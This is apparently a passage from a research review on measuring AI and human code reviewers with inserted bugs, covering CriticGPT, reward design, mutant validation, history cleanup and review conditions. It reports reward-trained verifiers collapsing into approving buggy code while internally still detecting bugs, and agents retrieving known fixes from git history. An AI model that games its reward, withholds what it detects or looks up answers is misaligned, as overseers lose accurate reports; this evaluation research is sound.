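Trained on inserted bugs, CriticGPT without the search learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. Its advantage over ChatGPT was therefore larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers also attribute this to CriticGPT's more cautious critiques, which contained fewer claims and fewer false ones, and to its having been trained with less computing. CriticGPT had both higher recall and higher precision on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

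Leaving out the tampered code hurt performance more. The researchers trained other critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. They think this happened because contractors with no known bug to refer to disagreed more, which gave the reward model less consistent ratings to learn from. This evidence is weaker than the rest because GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people. It also applies only to the amount of training the researchers could do.

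The tampered answers helped the critic on natural bugs, but they also determined what it looked for. Reporting only its recall on inserted bugs would have left out the kinds of error it had stopped mentioning.

McAleese and colleagues also checked whether the edits left an obvious trace. They trained classifiers to detect whether code had been tampered with, using equal numbers of tampered and untampered examples. Small models performed poorly, and performance improved steadily with model size. This rules out clues simple enough for a small model to learn, such as a telltale comment or a peculiar variable name.

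The larger models may have done better because they were better at finding the bugs, or because they had learned to recognise the style of a contractor's edit. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had suggested comparing classifiers with critics to find flaws that a model can detect but doesn't explain to people. Since the critics could explain many flaws that the classifier had missed, McAleese and colleagues concluded that the classifier wasn't a good enough measure of what a model can detect.

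Another experiment tested whether critiques help people judge code. The researchers had ChatGPT generate solutions to difficult programming contest problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference, although the contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, which left room for critiques to help.

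This result is a serious qualification, because nobody had chosen the bugs for being noticeable and the researchers measured whether people reached the right answer. The critic was weak, though. It was an early version without the search, and it had one attempt at each critique, while the solutions had come from many attempts. The researchers suspect that this mismatch explains the failure, but they didn't test whether more attempts would have helped the critic.

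The answers in all of these experiments averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens, compared with 4,376 for the FeatAdd changes described earlier, in which an agent breaks a project by adding a feature. OpenAI's researchers also didn't study bugs spread over many lines, or code that depends on other files.

### What followed CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues kept their tampered answers private because the answers came from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Outside researchers who want to test critics therefore need other material, such as the annotated errors in *FindTheFlaws*, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected for research on oversight.

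They also proposed having models do the tampering, hoping the bugs would look more like a model's own mistakes. Several groups have since done this, including those behind the self-play methods described earlier, which use tests to decide whether a bug is real and whether a repair works. Contractors are slower than models, and tests settle many of the disagreements that the 1-to-7 scale was meant to settle.

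CriticGPT didn't become OpenAI's code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT. The reviewer they describe can search a project's whole codebase and run code. In their tests, GPT-5 found more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it was shown only the proposed change.

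They tuned this reviewer for precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They describe the value of reporting a suspected bug as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verify}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the report takes 5, and a false alarm costs a further 10 in lost trust. The report is worth making if it is more than about 21% likely to be correct. If the bug is a typo that would cost only 5 minutes, the report is never worth making, because even a correct one saves no more time than it takes to check.

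Trębacz and colleagues apply different standards to a critic that scores code during training, which should catch as many mistakes as possible even if it raises false alarms. CriticGPT's purpose was closer to scoring code for training, which is a reason not to judge it only by how much its nitpicks would annoy a programmer.

Their own measurements of recall use issues that an earlier reviewer model had raised and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with a small computing budget, and consistently found more of them in code written by people than in code from OpenAI's coding model. They acknowledge that the list contains only issues people already knew about, so it can't show whether new findings are correct, a limitation that inserted bugs don't have.

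### Paying a reviewer for counterexamples

A reviewer trained on a reward will also learn from the reward's gaps. For example, a contractor who rates critiques may prefer one that sounds good. A program used instead of a contractor can confirm that code is broken but usually can't confirm that it is right.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when either verdict can earn a reward. They used the MBPP set-up described earlier, in which a small model labels a function "correct" or "buggy" and a program checks the input it gives as proof of a bug.

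| Model's answer | Reward on a buggy function | Reward on a correct function |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | $b$ | $b$ |
| "Buggy", with an input that works | $r$ | Cannot happen |
| "Buggy", with an input that doesn't work | 0 | 0 |

Hidden tests would have exposed every mutant, but the researchers deliberately left them out of the reward so that each mutant stood in for a bug that tests miss. Answering "correct" about a buggy function, which they call a bluff, therefore always earns a reward of $b$.

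Suppose the model finds a working input in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. Attempting to find one pays $pr$ on average, while the bluff pays $b$ for certain, so the simplest prediction is that the model keeps reporting bugs only if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For the 3-billion-parameter coding model described earlier, $p$ was 0.735 before reinforcement learning began. If the reward for answering "correct" were 0.3, the reward for a working counterexample would have to be more than about 0.41. At 0.35, the model would average a reward of about 0.26 when attempting counterexamples, and training would push it toward approving everything.

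Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven set-ups: the two code models, four versions of a logic puzzle, and a set of school maths problems in which the safe answer was "I don't know". They define a collapse as giving the right verdict on at most 20% of the buggy functions, or their equivalents in the other set-ups. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but both code models collapsed at a ratio of 0.95.

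Being above 1 wasn't always enough to keep recall up during training. Correct functions are also in the training data, and on those the model earns its reward by answering "correct". That pushes it toward the same answer on buggy functions. The researchers work out that a training step raises the model's tendency to report bugs only if

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted toward the functions on which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct functions. This pull fades once the model settles on the right answer for those functions. When $pr/b$ was 1.25, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs early in training and were still recovering when it ended.

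Removing the correct functions removes the pull, but with bad results. In one run at the same ratio, the coding model trained only on buggy functions called 92% of the held-out buggy functions buggy after 10 steps, against 26% in the run with both kinds. By step 30 it no longer called any correct function correct, down from 80% before training. Testing it only on buggy functions would have shown high recall without revealing this failure.

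A large reward for counterexamples causes a milder version of the same problem. When the ratio was 3, the coding model labeled 93% of buggy functions buggy after training, and the other code model, Phi-3.5-mini, labeled 87%. But they labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. When the ratio was 2, they labeled 79% and 78% of correct functions correct. So the larger reward raised recall partly by making the models more likely to label correct code buggy, even though they earned nothing for doing so.

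The check itself makes a difference, apart from the size of the reward. In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules, and could prove that it doesn't by listing everything that does. The researchers compared the real check with a lottery that rewarded such answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the real check gave more as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, five of the checked runs recovered and kept giving the right verdict, two others ended in between, and all nine lottery runs collapsed. In four checked runs where the ratio started at 0.95, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which was enough for trying to earn more reward than bluffing.

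The researchers also tested whether collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. On ten models that had since collapsed, the same classifier correctly identified which of two puzzles had a conclusion that follows 92% to 99% of the time. The models had therefore kept information that their answers no longer reflected. A reviewer with low recall after this kind of training may be able to detect far more bugs than it reports.

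The code results are tentative. The largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each code experiment only once. They tested the lottery and the classifier only on logic puzzles, so code models may behave differently in those tests.

The counterexample check also needs a reference solution, which ordinary requests to an assistant don't have. For a tampered answer, the version from before the contractor's edit is a rough substitute. An experimenter could run a critic's counterexample on both versions and accept it if the results differ. That would work only for code that runs on its own and returns something to compare, and it would reject counterexamples that expose ChatGPT's own mistakes, because both versions contain them.

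## Checking that each inserted bug is real and leaves no trace

Counting harmless edits as bugs lowers a reviewer's measured recall, and leaving traces that reveal the inserted bugs raises it. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of genuine bugs, and a set of 100 edits contains 10 harmless ones and 10 with an obvious trace. If the reviewer flags none of the harmless edits, all 10 of the obvious ones and 48 of the other 80, measured recall is 58%, which is close to 60% only because the two errors partly cancel.

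### Run both versions on the same input

The basic check is that the original code gives the right result on some input and the altered code gives a wrong one. In `amount_due`, the basket function from earlier sections, changing `>=` to `>` gives a wrong result for a member's basket of exactly 100. The experimenter records the input and both results, so anyone can later confirm the bug without relying on the person who inserted it.

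Confirming that an inserted bug is real requires testing the original code as well as the altered version. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains matched pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. One source offered 274 pairs, each with a reference design that should have been correct. In nine of them the reference failed its own tests, and in five more it didn't compile with them. In those 14 pairs, a test failure by the supposedly faulty design would not have proved that it had a bug.

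Qi and colleagues insert bugs into Java projects. They first reject edits that change only formatting, tests or build files, then check that each remaining edit roughly matches the type of bug they asked for. Finally, a test must pass on the clean project and expose the bug in the altered one. A compile error doesn't count as exposing the bug. About 63% of their candidates got through the whole process.

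Some tests fail at random, for example because they depend on timing. Wei and colleagues tell their bug generator to leave out any test that doesn't pass before the bug goes in, but a single run is weak protection. A test that fails 10% of the time will pass on the original and then fail on a harmless edit in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1). Requiring three passes on the original and three failures on the edited version reduces that to about 0.07%.

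### Rule out equivalent mutants

An edit with a recorded failing input can't be equivalent to the original. The difficulty is with mutants that pass every available test.

```python
def maximum(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

If a function returns `a` when `a > b` and `b` otherwise, replacing `>` with `>=` changes what it does only when `a` and `b` are equal. The mutant then returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number. No test on whole numbers can tell the two versions apart, so a reviewer who approves the mutant is right.

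No method can determine, for every mutant, whether it behaves identically to the original code. Suppose a function runs some program P and then returns 0, while its mutant runs P and then returns 1. If P stops, the two return different values, but if P runs forever, neither returns anything and they behave identically. A method that could correctly classify every mutant could therefore also be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

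Many cases are still easy. If a compiler turns both versions into identical machine code, they are equivalent, though different machine code doesn't prove that they behave differently. For the rest, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 language models on 4,390 Java and C mutants that people had already classified, using half for training and half for testing. It measures performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants.

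| Method | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model after fine-tuning | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt and no examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| Always answering "not equivalent" | 45.9% | 14.3% |

The last row follows from the share of equivalent mutants in the test sets, which is 15% for Java and 83% for C. GPT-4 did little better than a program that always gave the same answer.

Judging by its averages, the model with the best Java result recognised only roughly 64% of the equivalent mutants and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. Filtering with it would have cut the share of equivalent mutants from 15% to about 6%. Results on new code may be worse, because the researchers split the mutants at random into training and test halves, so mutants of the same 19 Java programs probably appear in both.

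The study is also a poor guide to current models because it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and no model that reasons at length, and its prompts asked for only a yes or no. An experimenter today would do better to ask a model for an input on which the original and the mutant behave differently, then run both on it. A difference in behavior proves that the mutant is a bug. If nobody can find such an input or prove that the two versions are equivalent, it is safest to drop the mutant.

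### Make sure the bug would reach a reviewer

Many teams run a project's tests automatically before anyone reads a change, and return the change to its author if a test fails. At Google, as described earlier, tests killed most of the mutants. Recall measured there on an unfiltered set of mutants would therefore mostly reflect bugs that reviewers would never see.

The experimenter therefore needs two sets of tests. The code with the bug must pass the ordinary tests, which a reviewer can assume someone has run, and fail a stronger hidden set. For example, the `or` mutant of `amount_due` passes the function's three tests but would fail a hidden test of a member with a small basket.

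Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, had language models write bugs meant to pass a problem's ordinary tests but fail a larger hidden set. The short Python problems came from MBPP, which has about three ordinary tests per problem, and HumanEval, which has about eight. The model received the problem, a correct solution and the ordinary tests. Its instructions were to find valid inputs that the tests didn't cover, plan a small change, and trace it through each test to make sure the test would still pass. The hidden tests came from EvalPlus, which has 35 times as many tests as MBPP and 80 times as many as HumanEval.

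The table gives the share of mutants that passed the ordinary tests but failed EvalPlus. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the five tried.

| How the mutant was made | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the ordinary tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Same model without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Showing the model the tests mattered less once it could retry. With up to two retries and feedback from each failure, the share on HumanEval rose to 98.2% with the tests and 83.5% without them. Anyone who can run the tests can therefore filter out failed attempts instead of showing the model the tests, but a model that couldn't see the tests needed about twice as many attempts.

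Judged by the hidden tests, these bugs were no subtler than the others. In the typical configuration, the median mutant failed between 10% and 30% of the hidden tests, whether or not the model had seen the ordinary tests. Kiele and colleagues didn't measure how hard the bugs are to spot by reading. A generator that looks for gaps in tests will also tend to produce bugs that appear on unusual inputs, so a set made only this way would be a poor measure of a reviewer's recall on other kinds of bug.

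### Audit the oracle

Even the EvalPlus tests miss some bugs. In the best configuration, 65 mutants passed both sets of tests. One of the researchers read them all and found that nine were equivalent to the original code and 49 were real bugs. In one, a function that counts how often a piece of text occurs gave a wrong answer when that piece was empty, a case no test tried. Discarding every mutant that survives the hidden tests would therefore throw away some of the subtlest bugs.

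The other seven were ambiguous. One problem requires a function that merges three dictionaries (tables of keys and values) but doesn't specify which value to keep when a key appears in more than one. A reviewer can't be right or wrong about a change to which value is kept, so that change doesn't belong in the set.

An oracle can also label correct code as buggy. In six of the original 120 pairs in Mahmud's collection, the "buggy" design did the same thing as the reference. Three of the six contained an explicit delay, which made their output lag behind the clock in the simulated test although the logic was identical. The other three disagreed with the reference only at the start of the simulation, in one or two of at least 100 comparisons.

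Twelve language models reviewed all the designs. The six mislabelled designs, 5% of the total, accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the models appeared to miss. Removing them lowered the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The mislabelled designs also made most of the models appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by one fine-tuned code generator. After Mahmud removed the three designs with delays, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

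Mahmud found the six by looking for designs that failed only a few comparisons and for features such as explicit delays. Neither criterion depends on the reviewers' answers. If an experimenter instead re-examined only the bugs that reviewers had missed, they would remove harmless edits from the misses but still count the harmless edits that reviewers had flagged as catches, so measured recall would be too high.

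The problem extends beyond hardware. *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of tasks that measures how well models change real projects, uses tests to judge the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and it had experts audit every task. A cheaper first pass is to have a model try to disprove each record. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, GPT-5.6 Terra did this with access to the code and its later history. It could reject a record only by citing evidence other than the message that came with the fix, which is only the programmer's own account.

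### Look for bugs already in the original

If the original program has a bug that nobody recorded, both versions contain it, and a reviewer who reports it in the supposedly correct version is counted as raising a false alarm. Suppose 5% of the originals have such a bug, and a reviewer catches 60% of these bugs and objects to 2% of truly correct programs. The measured false alarm rate would be about 5%, more than double the true rate of 2%.

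The stronger hidden tests should therefore run on the original too, but passing them doesn't prove the original is correct, since EvalPlus missed 49 bugs. It also helps to have several capable reviewers read the originals before the experiment and to investigate whatever they report. In Mahmud's experiment, all 12 models failed on only one module, and the fault turned out to be a mismatch between the specification and the reference. Before the experiment, Mahmud had also discarded 17 of 89 tasks from another source because the specification contradicted the reference.

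Programmers often repair several things in one fix, so undoing all of an old fix can bring back unrecorded bugs. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts 118 real bugs back into current versions of programs. Its builders have to separate the parts of each fix to avoid this problem, and check for later changes that completed the repair.

### Remove traces from the code

The most obvious clue is a comment that announces the bug, and Wei and colleagues forbid their generator to write such comments, as does SWE-smith. Comments that defend the bug are a subtler clue. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs inserted into machine-learning code, and the lowest-rated were open sabotage with made-up comments that tried to justify it. One of the highest-rated bugs has no such clue. The code should output each prediction's rank, but it outputs the indices that would sort the predictions.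 For scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, the ranks counted from zero are 1, 2, 0 and the sorting indices are 2, 0, 1, so the wrong output looks plausible because it contains the same numbers as the right one.

Names and specifications can also reveal the answer. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at it, and dropped eight of the 274 pairs because their specification or reference code still revealed it.

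Having a judge guess which edits are artificial can reveal traces that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's researchers trained classifiers to do this on their contractors' edits, as described earlier. Qi and colleagues paired 700 of their inserted bugs with 700 historical bugs of similar size from the same projects, and asked two language models which bug in each pair looked more realistic. The models picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

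A judge that can't recognise any trace would also score 50%, so Qi and colleagues made 100 of the inserted bugs conspicuous by adding needless helper functions, redundant wrappers and unnatural comments. The two models then picked the historical bug 92% and 84.5% of the time. The test couldn't detect formatting differences, because the researchers standardised the formatting of every edit before showing it to the models. If an experimenter skips that step in the real set, formatting could give away the inserted bugs and this test would miss it.

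The correct versions need the same treatment as the faulty ones. If a model rewrites a function to create a bug and the correct version is the programmer's untouched original, a reviewer may learn to identify the faulty version by the model's style. One remedy is to have the same model rewrite the correct version, then run the same formatter over both. For small edits, a mutant proved equivalent to the original makes a good correct version, since the same tool edited it and it contains no new bug.

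### Clean the version history

A reviewer that can run commands may find the answer in the project's history without reading the code. Most projects keep this history in Git, which stores each saved version as a commit. Researchers who test models on old bugs often give the model a copy of the project from before the fix, but the copy can still contain later commits, including the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent with such a copy of bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous content from web pages. Before it edited any code, the agent decided to look for the original fix in the history.

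This happens often enough to change scores. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to locate real bugs in large distributed systems, and automatically flagged any attempt in which the bug's public identifier appeared in the agent's visible reasoning or commands. It flagged 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4, but 4 after the later commits were removed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a test of eight models on 300 repair tasks in which none scored higher after a similar cleanup, and Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8 percentage points.

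Moving the project back to an old commit doesn't delete the newer ones. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists the places where they remain, including other branches, tags and Git's reflog. The surest fix is to delete the Git history and start a new one.

A repository's history can reveal an inserted bug. If the last commit contains the original line, a single diff command will show the edit. A review exercise therefore needs a history of just two commits, one with the project before the change under review and one that adds the change with the bug already in it. An agent with internet access could still download the original, so the experimenter should also block the sites that host it.

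### Allow for what a model remembers

Cleaning the commit history doesn't help if the model saw the original code during training. A reviewer that remembers the correct function can notice that one line differs, which raises recall even if it doesn't understand the bug. Remembering the function also makes the model less likely to object to the correct version.

A model that prefers familiar code could approve a bug restored from a project's past. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) points out that a bug exists before its fix and may spread to copies of the project, so the faulty version may be more common in training data than the fixed one.

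How much this matters in practice is unclear. Most of Mahmud's references come from a public collection that may be in the models' training data. The models did better on those designs than on newer ones, though the newer designs also differed in size. *SrDetection* (2026) compares a model's output on a problem with its output on variants of the same problem, and found signs of leaked problems in HumanEval, MBPP and a third collection, BigCodeBench. But *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) estimated how much better eight open code models do on material they have probably seen than on new material, and found an unexpectedly small advantage for Defects4J and CVEFixes, two public bug collections that researchers often suspect have leaked.

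Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model remembered the bugs from training by giving it bug reports without the code. It named 21.1% of the faulty functions. When the reports also included the bugs' public identifiers, which should have helped if the model remembered the fixes, it named 17.1%. With access to the code, it named 46.7%. They still don't rule out that training had some effect.

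The safest code to insert bugs into is private or newer than the reviewer's training data. An experimenter who has to use public code can rename and rearrange both the original and the buggy version in the same way, which makes the original harder to recognise, but then has to rerun the tests. Comparing the share of bugs caught in public and private code gives a rough idea of how much memory still contributes.

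### Checklist

| Check | How to do it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The bug exists | Run both versions several times on a recorded input; the original must pass and the altered version fail | Harmless edits and random test failures count as bugs |
| The mutant isn't equivalent | Find an input on which the versions differ, or drop the mutant | Reviewers lose marks for rightly approving correct code |
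| The bug would reach review | It passes the ordinary tests and fails a hidden, stronger set | Recall describes bugs that automatic tests would have stopped |
| The oracle is right | Inspect near-passes and unclear specifications, whatever the reviewers answered | Faults in the tests look like blind spots in the reviewer |
| The original is sound | Run the hidden tests on it, have several reviewers read it, and investigate their reports | Correct reports count as false alarms |
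| The code has no traces | Format and edit both versions the same way, then have a judge guess which is artificial, with some obvious fakes included | Recall measures skill at spotting edits |
| The history is clean | Create a new history with two commits and block access to the public project | An agent looks up the answer |
| The original is unfamiliar | Use private or recent code, or disguise both versions and compare recall with private code | A model compares the code with what it remembers |

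## Running the review so that the result means something

A set of bugs that passes every check can still give a misleading recall figure if reviewers see it under unusual conditions. How many bugs they find depends on what the experimenter tells them, how much code they read, and how often that code is faulty. The experimenter has to settle these conditions before the first review and report them with the result.

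### What to tell the reviewers

Instructions alone can change recall severalfold. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a change containing two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe cryptographic algorithm. One group received no special instructions. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups got the same instructions plus a security checklist, either a general one or a short one written for this change and its flaws.

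Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. If "eight times" refers to the odds, as it often does in analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, a reviewer with a 20% chance of finding a vulnerability would then have a 67% chance. Neither checklist significantly improved on this, including the one tailored to the flaws.

An experimenter who writes "find the bug" therefore measures what reviewers can do when warned, which may be far more than they do on an ordinary day. Asking for a normal review is a better way to measure everyday recall. Yang and colleagues do this with AI reviewers, which receive the change and its description but no hint that it contains a bug. Experimenters can safely tell reviewers that the code compiles and passes its ordinary tests, as Braz and colleagues did with all their participants.

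### The order of the files

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a bug's place in that list affects the chance that someone finds it.

They wrote a change of five short Java files for an invented project, so that no participant could already know the code. Two of the files contained a bug. In one, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount according to the documentation, but the code checked for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In the other, a list of shipping rates by country lacked a `break` statement after the United Kingdom, so the program continued into the next case and doubled the cost.

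Fregnan and colleagues randomly assigned each of 106 participants, 72 of them working software developers, to one of two versions of the code. One version had the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and the other swapped them. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders were alphabetical. They asked for an ordinary review and did not mention the bugs.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
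|---|---|---|
| Discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The gap for the discount bug is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011). The odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last file. The gap for the missing `break` could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position affected the discount bug more because finding it means comparing the code with its documentation, whereas an experienced programmer can spot a missing `break` as a familiar pattern. They didn't test this. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet about three-quarters of them thought position had made no difference.

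With the two bugs pooled, recall was 52% for one file order and 44% for the other. If two teams reviewed the same change with its files in different orders, an experimenter could mistake that gap for a difference in skill. The experimenter can avoid this by putting the faulty file in each position equally often, or by shuffling the files separately for each reviewer.

The effect may be smaller in everyday work. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 changes to open-source projects and found that the share of files later included in a bug fix rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This measure is rough, because a file can need a later fix for reasons unrelated to the change under review.

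Fregnan and colleagues' figures also come from fairly conscientious reviewers. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, the analysis includes only those who finished, and it excludes anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes. Dropping people who didn't try is sensible, but some real reviewers also approve changes quickly without comment, and their recall would be lower.

### How many bugs to put in one item

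Putting several bugs in each file yields more data per reading. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested how this affects recall. They took real source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens and had a language model rewrite each to contain 1, 3, 5 or 9 types of vulnerability from a standard list of 25. They then gave the file and the list to five models, including the one that had rewritten the files, and asked for every type present. The table shows recall for Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model overall.

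| Language | 1 per file | 3 per file | 5 per file | 9 per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

In C and JavaScript, recall fell by roughly half as the number of flaws rose from one to nine. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models tend to stop after finding a few. The Python results don't fit this pattern, since recall was highest with nine flaws.

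The inserted flaws may explain part of the fall. The model that rewrote the files had to add all the requested flaws at once, and no test confirmed that each one existed. If it added only six of nine, a perfect reviewer would score 67%. Precision was also at or near 100% in almost every condition, which is surprising for real code that probably had some flaws of its own. The models date from around 2024, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones.

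A small number of bugs may not affect people in the same way. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, participants who found one of the two bugs were no more or less likely to find the other, although with 106 participants the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect.

A limit on the number of findings makes the problem worse. If only a reviewer's top five comments count and each names one bug, recall on a file with nine bugs can't exceed 56%. Putting one bug in each item avoids these problems, but it doesn't suit an experiment on how reviewers cope with very faulty code.

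### How many items are clean

Most everyday code changes presumably contain no serious bug, although nobody has an exact figure. Benchmarks usually have the opposite mixture. Every task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark contains a bug. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 450 faulty changes and 50 clean ones for each of five programming languages, though some of the "faulty" changes have only minor problems, such as inconsistent names.

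The right answer to a clean change in Sphinx is "No comment". Clean changes make up a tenth of the final score, so a model that wrongly criticises all of them loses only 0.1. If it covered 60% of the known problems, it would score 0.54 instead of 0.64.

The proportion of faulty changes affects precision even if the reviewer behaves the same way. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faulty changes and objects to 10% of clean ones. If 90% of the changes are faulty, as in Sphinx, 98% of the reviewer's objections are justified, but if 5% are faulty, only 27% are.

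In theory, the proportion of items that contain bugs doesn't affect recall, because recall is calculated from the faulty items alone. But reviewers may behave differently when bugs are rare. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

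They explain it with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, $d'$) from the amount of evidence the person requires before answering "present" (the criterion, $c$). If $H$ is the share of targets that the person reports, $F$ is the share of empty displays in which they wrongly report one, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

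$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

For a code reviewer, $H$ corresponds to recall and $F$ to the share of clean changes the reviewer objects to. The table shows what happens when a reviewer's sensitivity stays at 2 while the criterion rises.

| Criterion | Recall | Objections to clean changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |

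This reviewer is equally good at telling faulty code from clean code in all three rows, yet recall falls by 34 points.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", a shift in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, which suggests that journals may have published striking findings more readily.

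If code reviewers respond in the same way, recall measured on a set where half or more of the changes are faulty will overstate their recall at work. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing this. The effect may be weaker in code review, because a visual search takes seconds and ends in a yes or no, while a review can take most of an hour and produces comments on much besides bugs. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every display whether they had been right, and code reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback.

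There is also a reason to expect the effect to carry over to code review. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, and reviewers who read one correct change after another might lose focus too. A language model that starts each review afresh isn't affected by the clean code it reviewed earlier, but its prompt or training may still build in an assumption about how common bugs are.

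Testing directly whether the share of faulty changes affects what fraction of bugs reviewers catch would take people a lot of time. If 5% of changes are faulty, getting 50 reviews of faulty code requires 1,000 reviews in all. At 40 minutes each, that is about 670 hours of work, compared with 67 hours if half of the changes are faulty. The test is easier with models, since the experimenter can run the same faulty changes in sets with different proportions of faulty code, or vary what the prompt says about how common bugs are.

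For most experiments with people, an even split between changes with and without inserted bugs is a reasonable compromise. The experimenter can tell reviewers that some changes may be fine, without giving the proportion, and withhold the results until the end. Someone using inserted bugs for training might instead give reviewers feedback as they go. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

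### Time and tools

Review times differ widely between studies. Wen's students had ten minutes per program, while OpenAI's contractors typically took about 50 minutes per answer. A tight limit probably lowers recall, but the evidence is indirect. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the flaw, but reviewers may have spent longer because they had already noticed something wrong. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, time spent did not predict whether someone found either bug. It is safest to run a small pilot, set a limit that few people reach, and record how long each review takes.

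The amount of computing a model may use is the equivalent of a human reviewer's time. Yang and colleagues found that half of Claude Opus 5's reviews ended within 35 steps, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's within 17. Raising the reasoning effort could lift the share of bugs caught from 36% to 57%, at about 23 times the cost. Prompts that encouraged more exploration improved results by up to 5.8% for 10% more money. A model's recall therefore means little unless the prompt, effort setting and cost are reported with it.

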